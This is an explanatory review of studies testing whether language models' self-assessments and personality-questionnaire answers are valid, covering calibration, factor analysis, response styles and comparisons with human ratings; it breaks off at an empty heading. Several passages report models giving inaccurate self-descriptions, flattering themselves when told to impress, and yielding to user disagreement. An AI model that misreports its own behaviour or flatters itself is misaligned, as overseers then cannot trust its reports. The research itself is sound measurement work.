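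In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). Removing problems that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's average forecast of success was 61.7%, and it settled nine, or 10.3%, with computer-checked proofs.

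| Forecast | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

These forecasts were poor as probabilities. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by saying 50% every time. But they still helped rank the problems. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model settled 23.5% of the problems it had rated at 75% or higher, against 7.1% of the rest. Someone with a limited budget would have done well to start with the problems the model rated highest.

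The evidence for this ranking is thin. If the forecasts had been worthless, a difference that large in favour of the top group would still have appeared about 7% of the time. Some of the successes were also related, since one argument settled two of the problems and another settled three.

A model can also make better use of its forecasts if it learns how often it fails. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in sequence, chosen so that the model could complete about half. Each success earned $1 and each failure lost $1, so a model that accepted every contract would break even on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon cut its acceptance rate to about half and began to make a profit, even though it had become no better at predicting which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost nothing. All the models chose sensibly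 given the probabilities they stated, so the losses came from overconfidence rather than bad decisions.

In these cases, one model chooses among tasks. The pairwise results do not support asking several models how confident they are and giving the task to the most confident one.

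## Do self-assessment questionnaires measure one trait in a model?

Researchers usually combine a model's answers to a questionnaire into one total, such as the sum of its ten ratings, each from 1 to 4, on the General Self-Efficacy Scale. Adding the ratings makes sense only if the scale is *unidimensional*, meaning that all ten items reflect the same underlying trait.

Suppose five of the items were about solving problems, the other five were about staying calm, and the two traits were unrelated. A model that rated the problem-solving items 4 and the others 1 would get a total of 25. A model with the opposite ratings would also get 25, so the total wouldn't describe either model.

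### What Cronbach's alpha can't detect

Researchers often defend a total score by reporting Cronbach's alpha. When all items vary equally, the formula is

α = k × r̄ / [1 + (k − 1) × r̄]

where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of items. Alpha depends only on these two numbers, so it carries no information about which items correlate with which.

Take ten items in two unrelated blocks of five. Items in the same block correlate at 0.6, and items from different blocks at 0. Of the 45 possible pairs, 20 are within a block and 25 are across blocks, so

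r̄ = (20 × 0.6 + 25 × 0) / 45 ≈ 0.267

α = (10 × 0.267) / (1 + 9 × 0.267) ≈ 0.78

Researchers usually accept an alpha of 0.7 or more, so a questionnaire that measures two unrelated traits would pass. Ten items that all correlate at 0.267 would have the same alpha. Adding items makes the problem worse. Two unrelated blocks of ten items, again with correlations of 0.6 inside each block, have an alpha of 0.89.

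A high alpha does show that the items share a good deal of variation, so the total doesn't mostly reflect quirks of single items. In the two-block example, the total measures a mixture of two things fairly consistently.

### How factor analysis finds the blocks

Factor analysis uses the whole pattern of correlations. In the simplest version, a single hidden factor F influences every item:

answer to item i = λᵢ × F + remainder

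The *loading* λᵢ measures how strongly the item is linked to the factor. If this model is right, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings, so items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. No single factor can reproduce the two-block example. A factor that fits the first block perfectly leaves all ten correlations in the second block unexplained.

*Exploratory* factor analysis is used to estimate the number of factors rather than assume it. A common first step is to calculate eigenvalues, which measure how much variation each dimension accounts for, in units of one item's variation. The two-block questionnaire has two eigenvalues of 3.4 and eight of 0.4. The questionnaire whose items all correlate at 0.267 has one of 3.4 and nine of 0.73. The largest dimension accounts for 34% of the variation in both questionnaires, so the second trait can be detected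 only from the second eigenvalue.

In *confirmatory* factor analysis, researchers decide in advance which items belong to which factor, then check how closely the predicted correlations match the real ones. Several statistics measure the match:

- *CFI* and *TLI* measure how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. Researchers usually want at least 0.95.
- *RMSEA* measures misfit per degree of freedom, which takes account of how simple the model is. It should be no higher than about 0.06.
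- *SRMR* is the typical gap between the real and predicted correlations. It should be below 0.08.

Questionnaires for people can meet these standards. *Share, Rotate, Split* (2025) surveyed students about group work in labs and modelled self-efficacy, agency, belonging and recognition as four separate factors. The CFI was 0.956, the RMSEA 0.056 and the SRMR 0.030.

Even if a single factor fits the responses perfectly, that factor may not be self-efficacy. If models differed only in how readily they agree with statements, their scores on all ten self-efficacy items would still be correlated, and the scale would appear to measure one trait.

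### Ten models on the General Self-Efficacy Scale

Jackson and colleagues gave the scale to ten models under four conditions. In the first, the model only filled in the questionnaire. In the other three, it first solved three maths problems, answered three common-sense questions (the "social" condition), or summarised an interview, a news story and a medical note. It then filled in the questionnaire in response to a second prompt and briefly explained its ratings. The table gives the totals.

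| Model | No task | Maths | Social | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 19 | 31 | 17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10 | 30 | 26 | 27 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 19 | 23 | 22 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
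| *Cronbach's alpha* | 0.915 | 0.843 | 0.785 | 0.881 |

The answers hardly changed when the prompt was held fixed. Each model filled in the questionnaire three times per condition, and 380 of the 400 item scores (95%) were identical all three times. Shuffling the items changed only one of the 40 totals.

The same totals could change a lot between conditions. Qwen3-30B gave every item the lowest rating when it had no task, for a total of 10, but scored 30 after three maths problems. Qwen3-4B's totals ranged from 17 to 31. The scale is supposed to measure a general belief about one's competence, which shouldn't change this much after three maths problems.

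Jackson and colleagues take the alphas as a sign that the ten items form a coherent scale, but note that this doesn't establish what the scale measures. The lowest alpha, 0.785, is almost exactly what two unrelated blocks of items would produce. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.609 to 0.962 for the social condition. The 0.881 for summaries is probably a misprint for 0.811, which is the midpoint of the published interval and matches the study's analysis of variance. Ten models are too few for a factor analysis of ten items, so the study can't show whether the scale measures one trait.

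Items can have very different average ratings and still measure the same trait. An arithmetic test can include one sum that nearly everyone gets right and another that nearly everyone gets wrong, and both can measure arithmetic. The ten models' ratings of an item about getting one's way despite opposition added up to only 11 or 12, when the minimum is 10, while their ratings of "When I am confronted with a problem, I can usually find several solutions" added up to between 34 and 37. This gap doesn't show that the items measure different traits, because factor analysis works from correlations, which don't depend on the items' averages. But since nearly every model gave the item about opposition a 1, it does little to distinguish one model from another.

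### Modest totals and perfect scores

The models' totals averaged 23.58, about six points below the adult average of 29.6. Only Grok 4's average across the four conditions was above the human average. If language models uniformly tended to praise themselves, most of these totals should have been high, so this is evidence against such a tendency, at least on this questionnaire.

Low totals don't necessarily indicate modesty, though. The items mention effort, coping and calm, and some models' explanations included the claim that these ideas don't apply to a program. Qwen3-30B's explanation for its lowest ratings made this claim about "effort", while GPT-5's equated effort with processing a problem. Models with more assertive and more humanlike explanations tended to have higher totals. Jackson and colleagues accept that a model trained to avoid humanlike claims may score low for that reason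 alone.

The models' responses to the follow-up questions are also hard to interpret. After the questionnaire, the researchers asked "Are you sure?" or something similar until the model said it was certain. In sessions where a model revised its ratings, the total fell by 1.3 points on average, and Gemma 3 27B's total fell from 21 to 10 after three such questions. The first ratings may have been slightly too high, or the models may have treated the question as a hint to lower them.

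The study offers little evidence on whether the totals track ability. All ten models answered every maths and social question correctly, so the totals could not correlate with accuracy on those questions. The model with the lowest total was therefore bound to show a mismatch like the one Jackson and colleagues cite, between Gemini 2.5 Flash's low totals and its perfect accuracy. Only the summaries varied in quality, and each model wrote just three.

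### Do models reproduce the human factor structure?

To find factors, researchers need many respondents who differ from one another. In a study of language models, a respondent could be a character the model plays, one run of a model, or the model as a whole, and the choice affects what the result means.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each play 100 invented people and fill in the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In human samples, the answers separate into five groups of items, one for each trait, but this didn't happen with any of the three models. The researchers also tested each trait on its own, first with a single factor and then with a factor for each of its three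 facets. The figures below are averages over the five traits, with the model's earlier answers kept in its context.

| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor | CFI, three facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Llama 2 had the highest alpha, but its answers fit a one-factor model by far the worst. Alpha alone would have made those answers look more coherent than people's.

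The comparison with people is less clear. A one-factor model fits people's answers no better than GPT-4's, and the two differ only under the three-facet model. If its facets can correlate, a three-facet model includes the one-factor model as a special case, so it shouldn't fit much worse. Its much worse fit to GPT-4's answers suggests that the researchers didn't let the facets correlate, or that the estimation failed for some traits. The missing five-group pattern is better evidence that the human structure didn't carry over.

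A model's total can be compared with a human average only if the questionnaire's structure in people also holds in models. *Position* (2025), which argues for developing tests specifically for AI, makes this point about *measurement invariance*. A questionnaire is invariant across two groups if respondents with the same level of the trait tend to give the same answers, regardless of group. Without invariance, the six-point gap between models and people on the self-efficacy scale could come from the wording of the items rather than a difference in self-efficacy.

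*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) treated each run of a model as a respondent. It compared 365 people with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo on the HEXACO-60, which measures six personality traits with ten items each. The expected six-factor model fitted the people's answers only moderately (CFI 0.75, RMSEA 0.07, SRMR 0.08). For GPT-3.5 it produced impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 the calculation never reached a solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so the analysis could not be done. When the researchers looked for factors without specifying them in advance, people's answers mostly formed sensible groups. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreement counts against the trait. These items were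 worded in a similar way but covered different subjects.

Peereboom and colleagues also show that the total scores would have been misleading. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on "sadistic cruelty" in a second questionnaire, which might have prompted a safety warning. But its cruelty scores rose with its scores for honesty and humility (a correlation of 0.40), whereas the correlation in people was −0.33. GPT-4's correlation was −0.22, close enough to the human figure that someone who looked only at totals might have called the questionnaire valid for GPT-4.

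However, repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for a population. If one person filled in a questionnaire 400 times, the small differences between attempts wouldn't reveal the traits that distinguish people. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may have this problem. Their results are good evidence that variation between runs of one model doesn't follow the human pattern, but they don't show what distinguishes one model from another.

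When a model plays different characters, the differences between their answers come from the prompts. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) therefore rejected conventional factor analysis as its test of structure, because the method needs random individual differences. A model may also have learned from human writing which answers go together. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) had five models answer a 44-item learning questionnaire as simulated students, and found that Gemini 2 Flash came closest to the expected dimensions. They also describe earlier work in which newer, larger models matched human personality data more closely than older ones. Such results show that a model can imitate a population of people, but not that its descriptions of itself have the same structure.

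*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects to the whole approach because factor models often fit badly or differ between human groups too. Both studies support part of this objection, since neither human sample reached the usual cut-offs on CFI. A low CFI alone is therefore weak evidence that models differ from people. Factors made up of reverse-scored items are stronger evidence of a difference.

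### One large dimension across fifty models

A common dimension appears across questionnaires when each model counts as one respondent. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item at a time. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then looked for the weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation between models. This first component accounted for 47.1% of the variation, and the next for 12.0%. The first component correlated at more than 0.5 (ignoring the sign) with 32 of the 45 scores, including those for empathy, mindfulness and personality.

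So much overlap between questionnaires on different subjects suggests that they partly measure the same response tendency. To identify it, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology interns rate about 300 items on six properties. Models at the high end of the component tended to agree more with statements about inner life, such as feelings and bodily experiences, and less with socially desirable statements. The researchers also told the models to answer as a typical human would. This instruction reduced disagreement between models on some items, and a score based on those items correlated at 0.864 with the component. This fits the idea that models differ in how readily they agree that they have human experiences.

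The six properties together account for only 22.1% of the differences in how strongly items relate to the component. The 47.1% describes the 45 summary scores, not all the individual answers, because reducing each questionnaire to one score discarded any further dimensions within it. Those dimensions can matter, since Contreras found five factors in the questionnaire written for models, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues mostly found two in larger models' ratings of their own work.

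A sample of 50 models also differs from 50 randomly chosen people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) warns that the usual statistics may not apply to models, because developers release only those that do well in internal tests, and design choices strongly influence performance. Models from one developer may also share training data and methods, which would make them less independent as evidence than the same number of unrelated models. Their scores on the component can still differ widely. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest score of all, −10.34.

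If the self-efficacy scale reflects the same tendency, its high alphas could come from differences in how readily models describe themselves in human terms. The explanations Jackson and colleagues collected suggest this, but no one has tested it on enough models.

### Agreement, flattery and wording

A *response style* is a habit of answering that doesn't depend on an item's content, such as agreeing with any statement. Sühr and colleagues measured this tendency to agree with pairs of opposite items. If a model rates both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" at 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, it scores 4 for extraversion on the first item and 2 on the second, which is reverse-scored. The difference, 2, is its *agree bias*. The bias was about 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while the average over a million people was close to zero. GPT-4's bias was higher than 89% of people's, which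 isn't unusual enough to rule out chance.

Newer evidence doesn't show a general habit of agreeing. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts, first as a choice between two options and then as yes-or-no questions. In English, the models chose the first option less often when they had to say "yes" to it. Braun concludes that they favour the word "no", even when it signals agreement, but his figures don't support the claim about agreement. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 2,915 times out of 3,394 when given both options. If it were consistent, it would have answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" equally often, but it did so only 1,390 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than consistency required. The English results look more like a tendency to reject whatever claim the question contains. There was no clear pattern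 in German or Polish, and none of the questions asked the models to describe themselves.

All ten items on the General Self-Efficacy Scale are worded so that agreement means high self-efficacy. A model that agreed with every item would score 40, and one that rejected every item would score 10. The scale has no reversed items to distinguish either habit from a real self-assessment.

Models can also favour answers that make a good impression. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that GPT-4's personality scores became more socially desirable as a prompt included more questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions with over 90% accuracy. Jackson and colleagues presented all ten items together, although a pilot with three OpenAI models found no significant difference from asking them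 one at a time.

Changing the response format can reduce socially desirable responding. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, play 50 characters with known personalities. The models answered once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make the best possible impression. When they rated 60 statements one at a time, the second instruction made the characters look better in all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the same statements were arranged in 30 pairs matched for desirability, so that a model might have to choose between being organised and being imaginative, only 4 of the 45 effects remained statistically significant.

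The pairs recovered the characters' intended personalities somewhat less accurately, partly because they yield 30 answers instead of the 60 from separate ratings. The models were told to look good, so the experiment measures how much they can flatter themselves on a questionnaire, not how much they do so without being asked. Flattery is also hard to reconcile with the low self-efficacy totals, unless training has made denying human qualities the more desirable answer for a model.

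Even without either habit, the wording of a prompt can change the result. *FATE-5* (2026) notes that personality scores vary with prompt wording and response format, and that models may have seen well-known questionnaires in training. It therefore recommends using several questionnaires and formats. On the self-efficacy scale, 95% of scores were identical under one prompt, but that doesn't show that a reworded version would give the same totals.

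### Validity scales for models

Clinical questionnaires such as the MMPI-3 include *validity scales*, which detect distorted response patterns, such as implausibly flattering answers or the same answer to every question. If scores on these scales are too high, the psychologist doesn't interpret the rest of the questionnaire. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts this idea to models' reports about their own answers.

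The data come from 20 models and 524 questions. After most answers, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. Cacioli calculated six indices for each model:

- how often it kept wrong answers
- how often it bet on wrong answers
- how often it withdrew answers that at least 85% of models kept
- how often it withdrew right answers
- how much more often it withdrew right answers than wrong ones
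- how often it made its more common choice, keeping or withdrawing

A model's reports are treated as invalid if its values are extreme, for example if it keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers or withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones. These rules flagged four models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B. Qwen 80B Think kept 97.4% of its wrong answers, so its decision to keep an answer gave almost no information about whether the answer was right.

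To test the rules, Cacioli correlated each model's decisions to keep an answer with whether the answer was right. The correlation averaged −0.20 for the four flagged models and 0.18 for the other 16. This test isn't independent of the indices for three of the flagged models, although Cacioli presents it as independent. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 1B withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones, which by definition makes the correlation negative. DeepSeek-R1's correlation of −0.80 accounts for nearly all of the negative average, since the other three flagged models had correlations close to zero.

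A second test used eight artificial ways of responding, such as keeping every answer or withdrawing only the wrong ones. The rules sorted them as intended, but the rules also passed a policy that keeps 80% of answers at random, even though its choices carry no information about correctness. The rule against withdrawing more right answers than wrong ones also has a cut-off of zero, so a model that withdraws answers at random will cross it about half the time. Gemma 1B crossed it by only 2.8 percentage points and broke no other rule.

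Twenty models are too few to establish what is normal, though the hundreds of answers from each are enough to show that some reports are useless. Cacioli's milder category, "elevated", depends on the average and spread of the models left after he removed the four invalid ones, so a different set of models would change its threshold. Two dimensions account for 94.6% of the variation in the six indices, but several indices count nearly the same responses, and two of them correlate at 0.99. Comparisons between developers rest on two to four models each. In 12 of the 20 models, the validity profile changed when the model had to decide how to proceed before answering. Cacioli calls the work a derivation study and says its thresholds need testing on new models.

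Most of these indices require an answer key, which a self-efficacy questionnaire doesn't have. A check for identical responses would still work, and it would flag the ten identical lowest ratings that Qwen3-30B gave when it had no task. But it wouldn't show whether those ratings reflected low confidence or a refusal to apply words like "effort" to a program.

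## How closely do self-reports match outside measures?

The main evidence that a questionnaire is valid is the correlation between its self-reports and an outside measure, but a correlation of 0.1 or 0.3 is hard to interpret without a benchmark. We can use human correlations as the benchmark, because psychologists have spent decades comparing people's self-ratings with their measured performance.

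### How well people judge their own abilities

In 1982, Mabe and West pooled 55 studies and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their own abilities and their actual performance. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) averaged the results of 22 such meta-analyses, including Mabe and West's, and also found 0.29. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.29 means that when two people are picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating performs better about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

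The 22 results range from 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as detecting lies, to 0.63 for competence in a foreign language. Zell and Krizan suggest that feedback explains much of this range. A language learner soon finds out whether others understand her, but people rarely learn whether someone they suspected was lying. Specific self-ratings also matched outside measures more closely than broad ones did (0.28 against 0.18), and self-ratings matched objective tests more closely than they matched other people's judgements (0.30 against 0.22). These comparisons rest on a few meta-analyses each, and Zell and Krizan didn't test whether the differences could be due to chance.

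Most of these studies concern ability, while questionnaires for models often concern habits. A closer parallel is the workplace, where employees and their supervisors both rate the employees' performance. According to *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009), the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.22, or 0.34 after correction for measurement error. In Western samples, employees also made a level error, rating themselves about a third of a standard deviation higher than their supervisors did.

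Assessing itself as accurately as people assess themselves is a low standard for a language model. *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a review of research on health, education and work, notes that other people sometimes predict a person's results better than that person does.

### A questionnaire written for models

If a model's answers to a human personality test don't match its behaviour, the problem may be the questions. A model doesn't go to parties, so an item about enjoying them may not describe any difference between models. Contreras tested this explanation by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or agreeing with a user who is wrong.

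Of these items, 240 are statements that a model rates from 1 to 5, for example "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible replies. Contreras avoided words for feelings, such as "enjoy", and absolutes, such as "always", because absolutes tend to get the same answer from every model. About half of the statements are reverse-scored.

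He gave every item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers, starting a new conversation each time. Factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors, and he kept the 100 statements that fitted them best:

- *Responsiveness* (29 items): adapting to the user, structuring replies and showing enthusiasm.
- *Deference* (26 items): keeping to what the user asked and withholding judgement.
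- *Guardedness* (16 items): refusing ambiguous requests and being cautious.
- *Boldness* (10 items): being original, confident and opinionated.
- *Verbosity* (19 items): adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of more help.

The five scales have very high Cronbach's alphas, from 0.930 to 0.974. Models also gave nearly the same answers each time. Their scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more with those from the last 15.

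However, the five-factor model as a whole fits poorly. Its CFI is 0.646, far below the usual standard of 0.95, and a stricter version in which each item may reflect only one factor reaches 0.528. Contreras notes that CFI tends to fall as items are added, but even with only the six best items per factor it was 0.813, which is still too low.

Contreras relies instead on replication, since separate analyses of the two halves of the runs produced almost the same factors. But both halves come from the same 25 models, whose answers barely change between runs, so close agreement was expected. In a harder test, which left out one developer at a time, most of the structure remained, but the verbosity factor changed substantially without OpenAI's four models. The number of factors is also partly a judgement. Contreras had chosen a statistical rule in advance, which gave 19 factors, many of them small,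 but he settled on five after comparing solutions with five to nine.

Even before anyone compared them with behaviour, the models' self-descriptions were very stable within one question format but unrelated between formats. Contreras had written statements and situations for the same twelve tendencies, so a model that rated itself as wordy should also have picked the wordier replies in the situations. Across models, the average correlation between the two formats was −0.07.

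### From self-description to behaviour

Contreras wrote 20 ordinary requests, four for each factor, to see how the models behaved. One was for restaurant recommendations, worded to invite an opinionated answer but not require one. Each model answered every request five times, for a total of 2,500 replies.

He recruited 151 people, who rated 300 of the replies on all five factors. Each reply usually had two or more raters, and the models' scores are based on a median of 37 ratings each. Three judge models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each rated all the replies except those from their own developer's models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

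| Factor | Self-report with humans | Self-report with judges | Humans with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Humans and judges agreed fairly well about how the models behave, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' own descriptions correlated at only 0.09 with the human ratings. If you used one measure to guess which of two models scores higher on another, you would be right about 67% of the time with a correlation of 0.51 and about 53% with 0.09.

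Self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, because humans and judges agreed more on this factor than on any other, yet the models' self-reports didn't match their ratings. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was 1.98 standard deviations below the mean, while human raters put the model slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was a little below average, while human raters put the model 1.92 standard deviations above.

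The result for deference is less informative because the models' self-ratings differed only slightly. All of them rated themselves as not deferential, with scores between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5.

Self-reports of verbosity matched outside measures more closely, with a correlation of 0.40, which is higher than the human average for ability. When Contreras analysed each of the 20 requests separately, the correlation was positive in 13. The self-reports had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words in a model's replies, compared with 0.26 for the number of disclaimers and 0.35 for the number of offers to do more. Models that call themselves verbose may therefore add more unrequested extras without writing more overall.

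Most of the 20 requests give a model little reason to be cautious, which may help explain the failure on guardedness. On the four that Contreras designed to test caution, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.35, and it was positive for each of the four. On the four designed to test responsiveness, it was −0.42. Each model had only six to nine ratings on each set of four, and neither result is statistically significant after correction for testing five factors, so Contreras treats both as ideas for further research. A larger set of requests that test caution could still change the conclusion about guardedness.

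### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Human raters disagreed a good deal about individual replies, which limits how high any correlation with their ratings can be. Dividing the observed correlation by that limit estimates what it would be without the noise:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of self-reports × reliability of ratings)

Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings by splitting each model's ratings into two random halves many times and checking how similarly the halves ranked the models. For guardedness it was 0.62. The self-reports had a reliability of 0.975, based on their consistency between runs. The corrected correlation is therefore

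−0.14 / √(0.975 × 0.62) = −0.14 / 0.78 ≈ −0.18

The correction makes the correlation slightly more negative. It always moves a correlation away from zero, so it can't turn a negative one positive, and it changes one near zero only a little.

The correction matters much more for verbosity. The human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, so even a perfect self-description would be expected to correlate with them at about 0.56. Dividing the observed 0.40 by that figure gives a corrected value of 0.71. The corrected values are 0.26 for responsiveness, 0.14 for boldness and −0.18 for deference. The average of all five is 0.15, still less than half of the corrected 0.34 for employees and their supervisors.

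A corrected correlation looks more certain than it is, because the division that raises the correlation also widens its margin of error. For verbosity, the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70 before correction. Dividing both ends by 0.56 gives about −0.3 to 1.3, though no correlation can exceed 1. The corrected value of 0.71 is therefore compatible with anything from no self-knowledge to excellent self-knowledge.

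The result also depends on which kind of reliability goes into the formula. Consistency between runs shows that a model rates the same statements the same way each time, but it doesn't cover the disagreement between statements and situations, where the correlation was about zero. If the aim is to measure a tendency that doesn't depend on the format of the question, the reliability of the self-reports is much lower than 0.975, and the formula can't correct for a measure that has almost no reliability.

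### How much can 25 models show?

The models answered more than 250,000 questions, but each correlation in the table uses 25 pairs of numbers, one pair per model. More answers from the same models would make each number more precise but would not add any pairs.

The standard way to get a 95% interval for a correlation is to convert it to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert back. With n = 25, the margin is 1.96/√22, or about 0.42. For guardedness, r = −0.14 becomes z = −0.14, so the interval is −0.56 to 0.28 for z and −0.51 to 0.27 for r. That range includes both a strong tendency for more guarded models to rate themselves as less guarded and the correlation of 0.22 found for employees and supervisors. Contreras used bootstrapping, which recalculates the correlation on many random resamples of the models, and got −0.49 to 0.16.

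Narrowing the margin to about 0.1 would take nearly 400 models. Even the count of 25 models may overstate the evidence, because models from the same developer aren't fully independent. Treating the 17 developers as the independent cases would widen the interval for guardedness to about −0.58 to 0.37.

The average across the five factors is more certain than the result for any single factor. Its bootstrap interval, −0.07 to 0.18, excludes both human benchmarks, 0.22 and 0.29. A rougher calculation that treats the five correlations as independent gives −0.09 to 0.27, which excludes only 0.29. Models probably describe their habits less accurately than people judge their abilities, but the study doesn't establish by how much. Contreras estimates that confirming even the correlation of 0.40 for verbosity would take about 50 models.

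With so few models, a scoring mistake can also change a result, and the wrong result can still look plausible. An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation for guardedness. Contreras later found that he hadn't reversed the items where agreeing should lower the factor score, so each score mixed items that ran in opposite directions. The positive correlation disappeared after he corrected this, but his main conclusion about weak agreement stayed the same.

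### Checking one language model with another

For responsiveness, the questionnaire self-reports have a correlation of 0.53 with the three judge models' ratings, well above the human benchmark, but only 0.18 with human ratings. A developer who relied on judge models to avoid the cost of human ratings could be misled into thinking that models report their own responsiveness accurately.

A model's self-description can match a judge model's ratings because the two share a source of error. Developers train most chatbots towards similar ideas of what a helpful assistant sounds like, and both the self-description and the ratings may reflect that ideal. Adding more judges wouldn't expose the problem if they had all learned the same ideal.

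Contreras checked whether visible features of the replies could explain the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings. They did not, as the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.67 after he controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. But when judges rated verbosity, they relied heavily on length. Their ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings, so checking a questionnaire against the judges' ratings would mostly test whether it predicts length.

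The evidence for a shared error on responsiveness is suggestive at best. A test of the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 gives p = 0.042, but Contreras ran it on only one of five factors, and the result wouldn't be significant after correcting for the other four. Noise in the human scores could also explain part of the gap. The judges rated all 2,500 replies and the humans only 300, so the human scores are noisier and should correlate less with everything.

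A second test allows for that noise. Suppose one real trait lies behind all three measures, and its correlations with self-reports, human ratings and judge ratings are a, b and c. Noisy human ratings simply mean a smaller b. The three observed correlations should then be

self-report with humans = a × b

self-report with judges = a × c

humans with judges = b × c

Multiplying the last two gives a × b × c². Because c² can't exceed 1, the correlation between self-reports and humans should be at least as large as that product. For responsiveness, the product is 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, but the observed correlation is 0.18. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.36 to 0.07, which includes zero, so a single trait plus noise could still explain the result.

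The pattern doesn't hold for every trait either. On guardedness and boldness, self-reports correlated slightly negatively with the judges' ratings and near zero with the humans'. Judge models therefore don't automatically confirm other models' self-reports, but a developer without human ratings can't know on which traits they will.

### Do personality scores predict what a model does?

Contreras compared different models. Other research has examined whether a single model's behaviour changes along with its self-description. For example, a model might describe itself as more agreeable under one system prompt than under another, and the question is whether it also gives in to the user more easily under that prompt.

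Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve chatbots questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and on self-regulation. They varied the system prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, and repeated each combination three times. The same models then did text versions of tasks that psychologists use with people:

- *Risk-taking*: choosing how many of 32 cards to turn over when some bring rewards and others penalties.
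- *Implicit bias*: matching names associated with different social groups to words such as "good" and "bad".
- *Honesty*: stating confidence in factual answers and then reviewing it.
- *Sycophancy*: answering a moral dilemma, then answering again after a user disagrees.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone should produce about 5%, so self-reports and behaviour may well have been related in some cases. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, and guessing would give 50%, so a developer couldn't have used research on people to predict the direction of a link.

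Larger models did somewhat better. Qwen3-235B matched the human direction 82% of the time and was the only model clearly above chance. With twelve models tested, one such result could be luck.

Han and colleagues also instructed models to play an agreeable character. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, while sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. Telling models to play a self-controlled character also changed their questionnaire scores without clearly affecting risk-taking. A developer who gave a chatbot a new character and checked the result only with a questionnaire would think the change had worked, even if the chatbot's behavior had barely changed.

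### Asking about one specific action

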